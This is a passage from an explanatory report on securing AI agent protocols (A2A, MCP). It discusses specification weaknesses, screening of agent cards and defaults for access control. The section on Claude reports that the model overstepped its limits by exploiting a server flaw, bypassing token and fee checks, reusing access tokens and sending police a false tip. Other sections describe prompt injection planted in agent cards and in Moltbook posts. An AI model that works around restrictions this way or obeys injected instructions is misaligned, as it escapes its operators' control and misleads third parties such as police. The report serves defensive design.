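The tool was therefore right about 11 of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. The paper calls the manual check an expert review, but the experts had developed the tool themselves, and outsiders might have judged some cases differently. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, of 84.6%. With a precision of 73.3%, this score implies the tool missed nothing, but it covers only the 17 candidates, so the number of weaknesses the tool never proposed is unknown.

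The map seems to have been essential. A language model given only the specification proposed nine attacks, but existing rules blocked most of them and none survived the review. A full run with the map cost about $41 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

The 11 weaknesses affect most stages of an exchange. A caller may keep receiving streamed updates after the operator has revoked its access. Agents can delegate a task in a circle so that it never finishes, and a paused task can wait forever because A2A sets no time limit.

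Lotfi and colleagues found these gaps in the text of the A2A specification and did not attack running services. A careful operator can add the missing checks without waiting for a new version of A2A, but one who relies on the specification would not know that they were missing. The team told A2A's maintainers about the two weaknesses it considered most severe, which concern conversations and delegation, and is working with them on changes.

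### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks into a "context", which lets an agent remember earlier parts of a conversation. Suppose a travel agency spends several days arranging a company retreat with the Lisbon hotel. The context might contain the company's budget, the guests' preferences and the terms the agency has already approved.

A2A ties each task to the caller that created it, but it doesn't require the hotel to do the same for contexts. If a rival agency has valid credentials and knows the context's identifier, it can start its own task in that context. The hotel's agent may then use the first agency's budget in its answer to the rival. The rival's messages also become part of the history, so they could distort what the hotel later tells the first agency.

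How serious this is depends on how easily the rival can get the identifier, which Lotfi and colleagues don't measure. If the hotel generates long random identifiers, the rival has almost no chance of guessing one, although one could still leak through a log or another agent. A hotel that only quotes public prices has little to lose even if the rival gets an identifier.

The proposed repair is for the server to record which authenticated caller created each context and refuse access to everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. Lotfi and colleagues tested this repair, and those for delegation and skills below, with programs that search a simplified model of a protocol for ways to break a rule. In all three cases, the programs found a way to break the rule under A2A's current protections but found none after the team added the repairs.

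### Identity lost along a delegation chain

Each A2A agent authenticates only its immediate caller. For example, a traveller might log in to a travel agent, which logs in to a booking agent, which logs in to a payment agent. The payment agent can verify that the booking agent is calling, but A2A gives it no standard way to check which traveller started the task.

This becomes dangerous when the payment agent needs the traveller's authorization. Its request passes back up the chain and appears to the traveller to come from the travel agent. Neither the traveller nor the service that issues the credential can tell which agent really asked, how many others are involved or whether the request is genuine. If the credential then passes down the chain, a malicious booking agent can keep a copy and reuse it, even though every agent in this example has authenticated correctly.

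A2A already recommends that a credential sent through other agents should work only for the agent that needs it. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can reliably apply this advice in a longer chain of agents, because the protocol doesn't identify which agent needs the credential.

Their repair has two parts:

- A signed token accompanies the task and records who started it and which agents passed it on. A request for authorization carries the same record, so the traveller can see where it came from.
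- The credential works only at the intended service, and only for an agent that proves it holds a particular cryptographic key. A copy is then useless to the booking agent.

OAuth has standards for both parts, but if one agent drops the token, it breaks the record for every agent after it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want the protocol to define the token. This might reduce privacy, since a hotel's payment company could learn which traveller started a task when it only needs to know that somebody will pay.

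The repair also can't stop an agent from misusing an authorization that the traveller meant to give. If the traveller allows the payment agent to charge €450 for a room in Lisbon, a complete record of the chain doesn't ensure that the traveller gets the room.

### Skills that nobody has checked

An A2A agent's card lists its skills, and the protocol offers no way to check the list. A malicious agent could advertise travel insurance for people with medical conditions, receive a traveller's health records, keep them and return an invented quote, all without breaking any A2A rule. If the travel agent that requested the quote passed it to other agents, they would have no technical reason to doubt it.

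In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar deception on the A2A project's own sample applications for travel, healthcare and finance. They placed an agent with a valid, harmless-looking card and hidden functions among honest agents, then measured how much worse the group performed its ordinary work. The study tested six kinds of attack, including this one, and several succeeded in every trial. The samples exist to demonstrate the protocol, so these success rates may not apply to finished products, but they are more worrying for developers who copy the samples.

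To address unverified skills, Lotfi and colleagues propose that an accountable third-party organisation sign a statement linking a skill to a particular agent and key for a limited time. The travel agent would already have a list of organisations it trusts, with their keys, and would require a valid statement from one of them before sending anything sensitive.

This would create a barrier for small operators, as Europe's licences for companies that connect to banks do, because somebody has to pay for each assessment. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that such a statement would not cover how the agent behaves while it runs.

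### What 310 agent cards contained

Few of the public agent cards that researchers have found look suspicious or malicious. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million web domains for an agent card at A2A's fixed address. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people read all the cards independently and agreed on how to classify 300. After they discussed the other ten, the final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

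The malicious card advertised a crypto analysis agent called Einstein. Its description included an instruction to any language model reading it that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for this kind of tool. This is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft, but a more dangerous instruction could arrive the same way, because the travel agent's language model reads the card before the two agents exchange any messages. A login at the hotel can't protect the travel agent at this stage, since it only checks who is calling the hotel.

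A signature on the card wouldn't solve this either. It proves that the holder of a certain key published that exact text, and Einstein's owner could have signed the instruction along with the rest of the card.

The survey is weak evidence about how common malicious agents are:

- One malicious card is too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the 310 cards were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 1.8%.
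- The sample was not random. The search could not find cards that operators share privately, and it probably missed many on subdomains such as agent.hotel.example.
- A card had to contain all eight compulsory fields from version 1.0, so the researchers may have discarded cards in older formats.
- The two readers judged only the text. An agent that steals data has every reason to publish a dull, accurate-looking card, so some of the 282 benign cards could belong to malicious agents.

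### How well language models spot a bad card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also developed a filter called SecCard. It checks the card's format, applies fixed rules to find signs of manipulation such as invisible characters, and uses a language model to judge the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a manipulative card can cause a wrong verdict but can't trigger any other action.

The researchers compared nine models as judges. They first used the 310 real cards and counted the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as bad. They then took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, with a different kind of manipulation in every version.

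| Model | Bad real cards caught | Benign real cards wrongly flagged | Altered cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
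| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% |

Three models caught every bad real card, but they also flagged between 28% and 47% of the benign ones. An automatic filter with that error rate would exclude a large share of honest agents. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 bad real cards but only a third of the altered ones, so results from the small real sample poorly predict how well a model detects deliberate attacks. Detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% on another 260 cards that a language model had invented for the study.

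GPT-5.5 did best on the altered cards and wrongly flagged only one of the 60 originals. Even this error rate matters when bad cards are rare. Suppose a directory screens 1,000 cards, of which ten are bad. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would flag about ten bad cards and about 17 honest ones. That is fine if a person reviews all 27, but rejecting them automatically would be unfair to the owners of the 17 honest cards.

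Real attackers might also do better than these tests suggest, because they can try different wordings on a public model until one passes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future research.

### Claude and the false police tip

An agent from a known company can also misbehave without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its model Claude acted improperly on real websites. In some, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data. In others, it submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

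According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July, it used a Philadelphia police form on a site about unsolved murders to send a tip suggesting it might have information about a case. The website's system marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police.

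Anthropic had barred its Claude model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's tip to police mentioned a person "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

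The form was open to strangers, and the police have good reason to keep such forms open, because a frightened witness may not want to create an account. A compulsory login might have stopped this tip, since the model had instructions not to log in or create an account. However, Anthropic describes most of the cases in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude also reused access tokens. An agent that does this can sometimes get past the check meant to limit it.

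The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was in the website's records, but the police didn't know that an AI had written it. If the request had carried a signature naming Anthropic, the police could have traced it themselves, but only if somebody had looked through the spam.

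After finding the problem, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, began changing Claude's training and notified the agencies involved. Holding a company responsible can therefore lead to real changes, but here that depended on Anthropic investigating its own model and disclosing the results, which a less careful operator might not do.

### Moltbook and the price of a new identity

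Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets AI agents post and comment while people watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

Credentials on Moltbook were easy to get. The security company Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register, and it did not check that an "agent" was AI. InternetUA's *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* (2026) reports that people had written or prompted some of the most widely shared posts, partly to promote their own AI products. It also reports that about 2.6% of posts contained prompt injections, instructions meant to take control of other agents.

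An account on Moltbook showed only that somebody had asked for one. If the site banned an agent, its owner could register another almost immediately. A hotel that gives an API key to anyone with an email address has a similar problem. It can tell which key a bad booking came from, but may not know who holds the key or whether that person holds fifty others.

Moltbook's credentials also leaked. Researchers disclosed on 31 January that the site had left its database open, exposing 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million agent tokens, according to a security notice reproduced in *A Social Media Network Exclusively for AI Agents* (LampLighter, 2026). Anyone who copied a token could have posted as the agent it belonged to, and the site would have treated the post as properly authenticated.

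### Attribution, revocation and sanctions

People who favour authentication can accept all of this evidence. Their best reply is that identity is useful even when it does not prevent misconduct, because it helps the victim find out who is responsible, withdraw their access and make them pay for the damage.

The A2A repairs support this reply because they depend on authentication, even though authentication alone isn't enough to fix the weaknesses. A hotel can't restrict a context to its owner without knowing who is calling, and a record of a delegation chain is useless if the agents in it can give false names.

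*Attribution* requires an identity that leads to someone who can be held responsible for the agent. A token on Moltbook led to an account that might not have a real person's name on it. A domain is somewhat better, although an attacker can register one cheaply. A licence or a contract is better still, because the hotel then knows which company to contact and possibly which court to use.

*Revocation* limits further harm if it takes effect quickly, but it is weaker if the caller keeps receiving updates afterwards, as A2A currently allows. If the hotel blocks an MCP client ID shared by all copies of an application, it also blocks every honest traveller who uses that application. Giving each agent its own identity would let the hotel block only the one at fault. But it would also make it easier for a dishonest owner to continue with another agent, unless the hotel can see that both belong to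 the same owner.

Sanctions deter cheating only if an agent's owner has something to lose. Suppose a fraudulent booking earns the owner of a travel agent €40, and the hotel traces half of such bookings. Cheating pays on average as long as the owner loses less than €80 for each traced booking. Better authentication may help the hotel trace more bookings, but it doesn't increase the loss from each one. If a new identity is free and there is no other penalty, the owner loses almost nothing and can continue.

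Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can easily return under a new name, a community can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a cheat who has come back. It can protect itself by treating all newcomers with some distrust until they have earned a reputation, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A hotel, for example, might ask an unknown travel agent for a deposit, or let it reserve only one room at first.

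Deterrence also assumes that someone chose to misbehave. Nobody at Anthropic decided to send the police a false tip, so the threat of a penalty could have helped only by giving the company a stronger reason to test and supervise its model. When an attacker uses a stolen token, the penalty can fall on the wrong party. The attacker loses little when the hotel revokes the token, but the agent's real owner has to explain bookings it never made.

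## Which defaults limit which kinds of misbehaviour

Stricter entry defaults mainly limit unknown agents. They do much less to limit an approved agent that oversteps its task or an intermediary that misuses a credential, because those agents have already passed the check. Limits on those agents come from other defaults, such as how much a token permits and how quickly the hotel can cancel it, but MCP and A2A require very few of them.

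### What each entry default stops

An open default lets anyone connect without credentials, while an authenticated default lets anyone connect who proves an identity. An approved default also requires a person or an administrator to accept the other party first. In the row on false cards, the travel agent does the checking because the danger is a false hotel.

| Misbehaving agent | Open | Authenticated | Approved |
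|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outsider | No limit. The hotel can block a network address, but the outsider can change it. | Some limit. A stranger still gets in, but the hotel can block the same identity next time. | Strong limit. The stranger waits until somebody accepts it, though the approver may know too little to judge. |
| Agent with a false card | No limit. The travel agent relies on whatever card it finds. | Some limit. Checking the card against the hotel's known key reveals a copy, but not a lie that the card's real owner signed. | Fairly strong limit. A reviewer can compare the card with the real business, but the card may change later. |
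| Known agent that oversteps its task | No limit beyond the rules for everyone. | Little limit. The hotel can trace ten unwanted reservations and suspend the account, but only afterwards. | Little limit. The agent has already passed, and staff may watch it less closely as a result. |
| Intermediary that misuses credentials | No limit, although the hotel has issued no token to steal. Payment details are still at risk. | Possibly worse than open, because there is now a token worth copying. | Some limit if somebody approves every agent in the chain. Approving only the first does nothing about the others. |
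| Cheap or copied agents | No limit. | Little limit if identities are free. Requiring a deposit for each one helps more. | Strong limit if a person approves each owner, but weak if one approval covers an application and all its copies. |

These ratings are judgements based on evidence from email, databases, APIs and agents, because no published experiment seems to have compared the three defaults directly. The row on intermediaries is probably the least obvious. A hotel that starts requiring tokens creates something worth stealing, so when it introduces them it should also limit what each one can do.

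The ratings for approval also assume that somebody has time to review each agent properly. Two calculations show how much work that takes and the consequences of a mistake.

### Screening 1,000 unknown cards

Suppose a hotel group receives 1,000 unfamiliar agent cards and lets GPT-5.5 decide which agents to admit. Assume the cards resemble those Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found on the web, 9% of which were suspicious or malicious ("untrusted"), and that GPT-5.5 performs as well as it did on those.

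- Of the 1,000 cards, 90 are untrusted and 910 are good.
- The model catches 89.3% of the untrusted cards, so it stops about 80 agents and admits 10.
- It wrongly flags 5.0% of the good cards, so it refuses about 46 good agents.

More than a third of the 126 refusals are therefore mistakes. A different model would make different mistakes:

| Model | Untrusted agents stopped | Untrusted agents admitted | Good agents refused |
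|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 10 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 0 | 416 |

GPT-5.5 refuses about six more good agents than Gemini for each additional untrusted agent it stops, so it is the better choice only if admitting an untrusted agent costs the hotel group more than about six times as much as refusing a good one. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 makes sense only if admitting an untrusted agent costs more than about 38 times as much as refusing a good one.

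The result for GPT-5.5 is uncertain because the real sample contained only 28 untrusted cards. The model's true detection rate could plausibly be from 72% to 98%, so it could admit between 2 and 25 of the 90. Only about three of the 90 would be clearly malicious, and the rest would be suspicious.

A person could review the flagged cards before the hotel group refuses anyone. At five minutes a card, that would take about ten and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The review could prevent most of the 46 good agents from being refused, but it would not catch the 10 untrusted agents that the model had let through.

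### 10,000 approvals or 250 registrations

Suppose 200 travel agents want to work with 50 partner hotels. Approving every pair separately takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 decisions, while a shared registry that checks each party once needs only 200 + 50 = 250. At five minutes per decision, the pairwise approvals take 833 hours and the registrations take 21. For the same total effort, each registry check could take 40 times as long as a pairwise approval.

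A wrong decision by the registry affects many more connections, though. Suppose two of the 200 travel agents are fraudulent and any reviewer misses a fraud one time in ten:

- With pairwise approval, the hotels make 100 decisions about the two fraudulent agents and get about ten wrong. If they decide independently, each fraudulent agent is almost certain to get into at least one hotel, and on average it gets into five.
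- With a registry, there is an 81% chance that neither gets in. But a fraudulent agent that does pass can reach all 50 hotels.

The average number of bad connections is ten either way, but with the registry, bad outcomes are rarer and much larger. The registry can also use the time it saves for longer reviews. If these cut missed frauds from one in ten to one in fifty, the average falls to two. Hotels that all read the same card would tend to make the same mistakes, so pairwise approval may spread the risk less than this calculation implies.

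When somebody discovers the fraud, the registry can remove the agent with one decision, as long as the hotels check the registry regularly. Under pairwise approval, many hotels might each have to remove the agent separately. A wrong refusal is worse under a registry, because an honest travel agent loses all 50 hotels at once. Registries therefore need an appeal process more than individual hotels do.

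An attacker who took over the registry could approve anyone. The security layers that *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes for MCP, A2A and similar protocols rely on such a registry, and the paper acknowledges that the registry's compromise "would be catastrophic".

### Which later limits the protocols include

Neither calculation covers what an agent does after it is let in. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed ways to deal with this. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information such as certifications or past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes other shared systems outside the agents, including ways to report incidents and undo harmful actions.

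The table shows how far MCP and A2A support seven defaults of this kind. The MCP entries apply when the operator has turned authorization on.

| Default | MCP | A2A 1.0 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Recommends short lifetimes and requires a check that the token is for this server | Permits them, but leaves scope and lifetime to the operator | Common in ordinary web services |
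| Identity carried along a delegation chain | Lacks it, but forbids servers to pass on tokens | Lacks it | Checked in a simplified model |
| Third-party attestation of skills | Lacks it | Lacks it, although an agent's owner may sign the card | Checked in a simplified model |
| Stricter limits for newcomers | Permits them | Permits them, and recommends rate limits in general | Proposed for agents |
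| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Recommends that a person can refuse any tool call | Permits it | Mixed results from older software prompts |
| Shared logs | Lacks them | Lacks them | Proposed for agents |
| Fast revocation | Permits it | Recommends a way to revoke credentials, but sets no deadline | One experiment on agents' stored memories |

Kang and Diponegoro also gave the protocols low scores in June 2026, using a different method. They scored five protocols on membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human and audit, with two points for full support and one for partial. MCP and A2A each got one point out of twelve, and no protocol got more than two. MCP's point was for structured records of tool calls, although nothing in the protocol prevents somebody from altering them. A2A's was for letting agents declare their abilities on a card and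 appear in a directory.

These scores exaggerate the gap for a hotel, because Kang and Diponegoro asked whether agents could govern themselves as a community, and a hotel doesn't need its booking agents to vote. The missing rules on removal, escalation and audit matter more, though the scoring is strict there too. ANP scored zero for escalation, although it requires a person to confirm payments. Kang and Diponegoro also point out that anyone could add governance rules to A2A through its extension system, but that nobody had done so.

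### Tokens and delegation chains

A narrow token is the most direct limit on an agent that oversteps. If the token permits one reservation and the server enforces this, the travel agent can't reserve ten rooms, whatever its reasons. A short lifetime limits the damage from theft, because somebody who steals a ten-minute token can use it for at most ten minutes.

Short-lived access tokens are inconvenient for long tasks because the client has to keep renewing them. It usually does this with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. For applications that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, Model Context Protocol requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same one, the later attempt fails and reveals the theft. The Agentic AI Foundation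 notes that agents' tasks may also need more permissions as new information arrives, so an operator that gives tokens too few permissions will often interrupt the work.

In a longer chain, the hotel also needs to know whom an agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth with separate credentials for the user, the agent and the permission that the user gave the agent. The hotel can then confirm that a real person authorised the booking without treating the agent as that person. South and colleagues would also let people describe permissions in ordinary language. This is convenient, but somebody has to turn a request such as "book somewhere nice" into a limit that software can enforce.

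Zou and colleagues add a stricter rule under which each delegation can only reduce an agent's permissions. Suppose the travel agent may check prices, reserve and pay, and it gives a booking agent permission only to check prices and reserve. The booking agent can't give anyone permission to pay, because it never had that permission. Its credential also expires no later than the travel agent's, and revoking the travel agent's credential cancels every credential below it.

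When two independent agents meet, InterSAGE calculates what they may do together as

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(A) and S(B) are the permissions of the two agents, S(policy) is what the receiving agent's owner allows this caller, and ∩ means "only what appears in all of them". If the travel agent may check prices, reserve and pay, the hotel's agent may check prices, reserve and read the guest list, and the hotel allows new callers only to check prices, then the session permits only price checks. If the hotel's administrator mistakenly allows everything, the session still permits only price checks and reservations.

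This is a properly closed default, but it could block useful work, because people often hire an agent to do something their own agent can't. If the permission is defined as "write to the reservation database", the travel agent doesn't have it, so the session wouldn't include it. Designers would have to define it as something like "request a reservation" instead.

Zou and colleagues leave formal proofs, speed tests and attack exercises to later work. They also exclude cases where hidden instructions lead an agent to misuse its legitimate permissions. InterSAGE would therefore help more against dishonest intermediaries than against a known agent that reserves too many rooms within its limits.

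The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bans passing tokens along, which is a more modest protection that developers can apply now. According to MCP's earlier security guidance, passing tokens along can let clients bypass a service's rate limits and make it impossible to tell clients apart in the logs.

### Attested skills and limits on newcomers

InterSAGE also requires a signed credential for each skill an agent advertises. Before the travel agent contacts a hotel agent that offers group bookings, it would check four things:

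1. The skill's distributor signed the credential.
2. The credential names this particular agent.
3. The skill needs no permission that the agent lacks.
4. The credential has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

These checks stop an agent from copying another's credentials. They don't show that the skill works as described, because the company that distributes the skill issues the credential and the registry's endorsement is optional. A fraudster could sign and distribute a fake insurance skill. The independent assessor that Lotfi and colleagues suggest would give the traveller better evidence.

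Anbiaee and colleagues point out that an MCP client connected to several servers may run a tool from the wrong provider, because MCP doesn't require a check that the tool comes from the expected one.

Limits on newcomers address the harm that many agents can do together, but a limit on each agent is easy to get around. If a 100-room hotel lets each new agent reserve one room, an attacker can fill it by creating 100 agents. The hotel can instead limit all newcomers together to, say, ten rooms, so that the attacker can hold at most ten no matter how many identities they create. The attacker can still take all ten and shut out honest newcomers, so the hotel might also ask for a refundable deposit. MCP's November 2025 revision required servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but it set no specific limit and no separate rule for newcomers.

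InterSAGE would make it easier to see that many agents belong to one owner. Its credential identifies the developer, the exact code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. A hotel could block one operator's agents without blocking everyone who uses the same application. But the credential may identify the operator only by a Google or GitHub login, and one person can easily have several.

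### Confirmation, logs and revocation

A confirmation step can stop an agent from doing something its user didn't intend, if the user reads the request. Because the Model Context Protocol leaves the form of confirmation to each application, the hotel can't tell whether the travel agent asked anyone. For expensive bookings, the hotel could send its own confirmation link to the traveller's phone. Hotels should do this sparingly, because the traveller would have to respond before the room was secured. They can reduce the need for it by making actions reversible, for example by allowing free cancellation for an hour.

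Shared logs help people discover misuse and prove who was responsible, but they don't stop the action itself. In InterSAGE, the agent's software signs a record of each action and includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous record. If somebody later alters one record, the codes after it no longer match. A hotel group could compare such logs to find one operator behind hundreds of small bookings at different hotels. The logs would also reveal a lot about travellers and each hotel's business, so the group would need rules on who can read them.

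A public log can also limit abuse by the registry. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a log of every identity and credential that a registry issues. If nobody can remove entries undetected, it is harder for a registry to hide a credential it should not have issued.

Fast revocation limits how long any kind of misbehaving agent can do harm. It requires the hotel to check a credential's status on every request or to use tokens that expire quickly. Mistaken revocations also take effect quickly. If somebody wrongly revokes a travel agency's main credential under InterSAGE, all the agency's agents stop working, even those halfway through a booking.

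Fane distinguishes suspension, which the provider can reverse, from permanent revocation. The draft also lets agents replace their keys, with the old and new keys both valid for seven days by default. This overlap is convenient for routine changes but dangerous after a theft, when the owner should cancel the old key immediately.

Cancelling a credential doesn't remove what an agent remembers. A booking agent that has stored the instruction "this agency can book on account" may keep following it after the hotel ends the arrangement. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this problem on systems that store agents' memories. In five scenarios, the agent's instructions included a rule that should have prevented an unsafe action, but agents on the two exposed systems still took that action in 116 of 900 runs (12.9%). Most of these runs came from one scenario about deleting backups, and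 without it the rate was 4.6%. In four other scenarios without such a rule, agents acted on revoked entries in 64% to 94% of runs.

When software removed revoked entries before the model could read them, the rate fell to zero in all nine scenarios. Operators should therefore enforce revocation in software and not rely on telling the model to ignore old permissions.

### Opening some actions and closing others

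A hotel can combine these defaults, for example by letting anyone read public information, such as prices, but requiring authentication for any change, such as a booking. The hotel still pays for the computing that anonymous queries use, and competitors can collect its prices. Guest records would need protection too, even though reading them changes nothing.

This is fairly simple in MCP, where the server knows which tool the client is calling. In A2A, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a card can state which scopes each skill needs, but those scopes are harder to enforce. The hotel could avoid the problem by running two agents at separate addresses, one for price queries and one for bookings. If the price agent has no access to the booking system, a misleading message can't get it to reserve a room.

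The permissions file that Marro and colleagues propose for websites can make a similar division, but agents can ignore it. The hotel should therefore still enforce its booking rules on its server.

Another option is to leave the card public and require credentials for every call. Operators already do this with web logins, so it is the best tested of these designs, although Zhou and colleagues found that the logins often have flaws. This design protects the hotel from anonymous callers and lets new customers find it. The travel agent still has to screen cards itself, and a hotel that wants new customers needs a quick way to issue credentials.

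### Probation for new agents

Probation gives a new agent limited access and expands it as the agent builds a record. It suits cases where the hotel can't learn much about an agent in advance but can observe results, such as whether guests arrive and pay. Friedman and Resnick's work on cheap pseudonyms supports the idea in theory, but nobody seems to have tested it on agents from different companies.

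Fane's draft shows how hard the details are to get right. It gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1 based on nine factors, such as successful signature checks, completed actions and security alerts. A score below 0.25 blocks the agent, and a score of 0.90 or more makes it eligible for financial operations. Age and history count for only 5%, so an agent with zero for age and history but perfect results on everything else would score 0.95 and qualify for the highest level.

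The result is even less predictable for an agent with almost no record. Fane excludes factors without data and shares their weight among the others. If a new agent's only data is a few passed signature checks, that one factor determines the whole score. The formula then multiplies that score by a "confidence" value based on how much data is available. With full confidence, the agent scores 1.0 and could handle payments on its first day, but with a confidence of 0.2 it scores 0.2 and the system blocks it. The draft doesn't define how much data is enough for full confidence. A fixed rule would be safer, such as not allowing an agent to hold more than one room until it has completed five stays.

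An operator could also use card screening to decide who starts on probation, by refusing malicious cards and restricting suspicious ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' results suggest this would be too harsh, because GPT-5.5 labelled about four in ten of the merely suspicious altered cards as malicious. A person should probably review cards labelled malicious before the operator refuses them.

Other software also needs a way to detect that an agent is on probation. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes standard labels, including "sandboxed" for an agent with reduced permissions and "quarantined" for one isolated after unusual behaviour. The labels are optional, and an agent may apply them to itself. They could help a company track its own agents, but a hotel shouldn't rely on a stranger's agent to report that it is quarantined.
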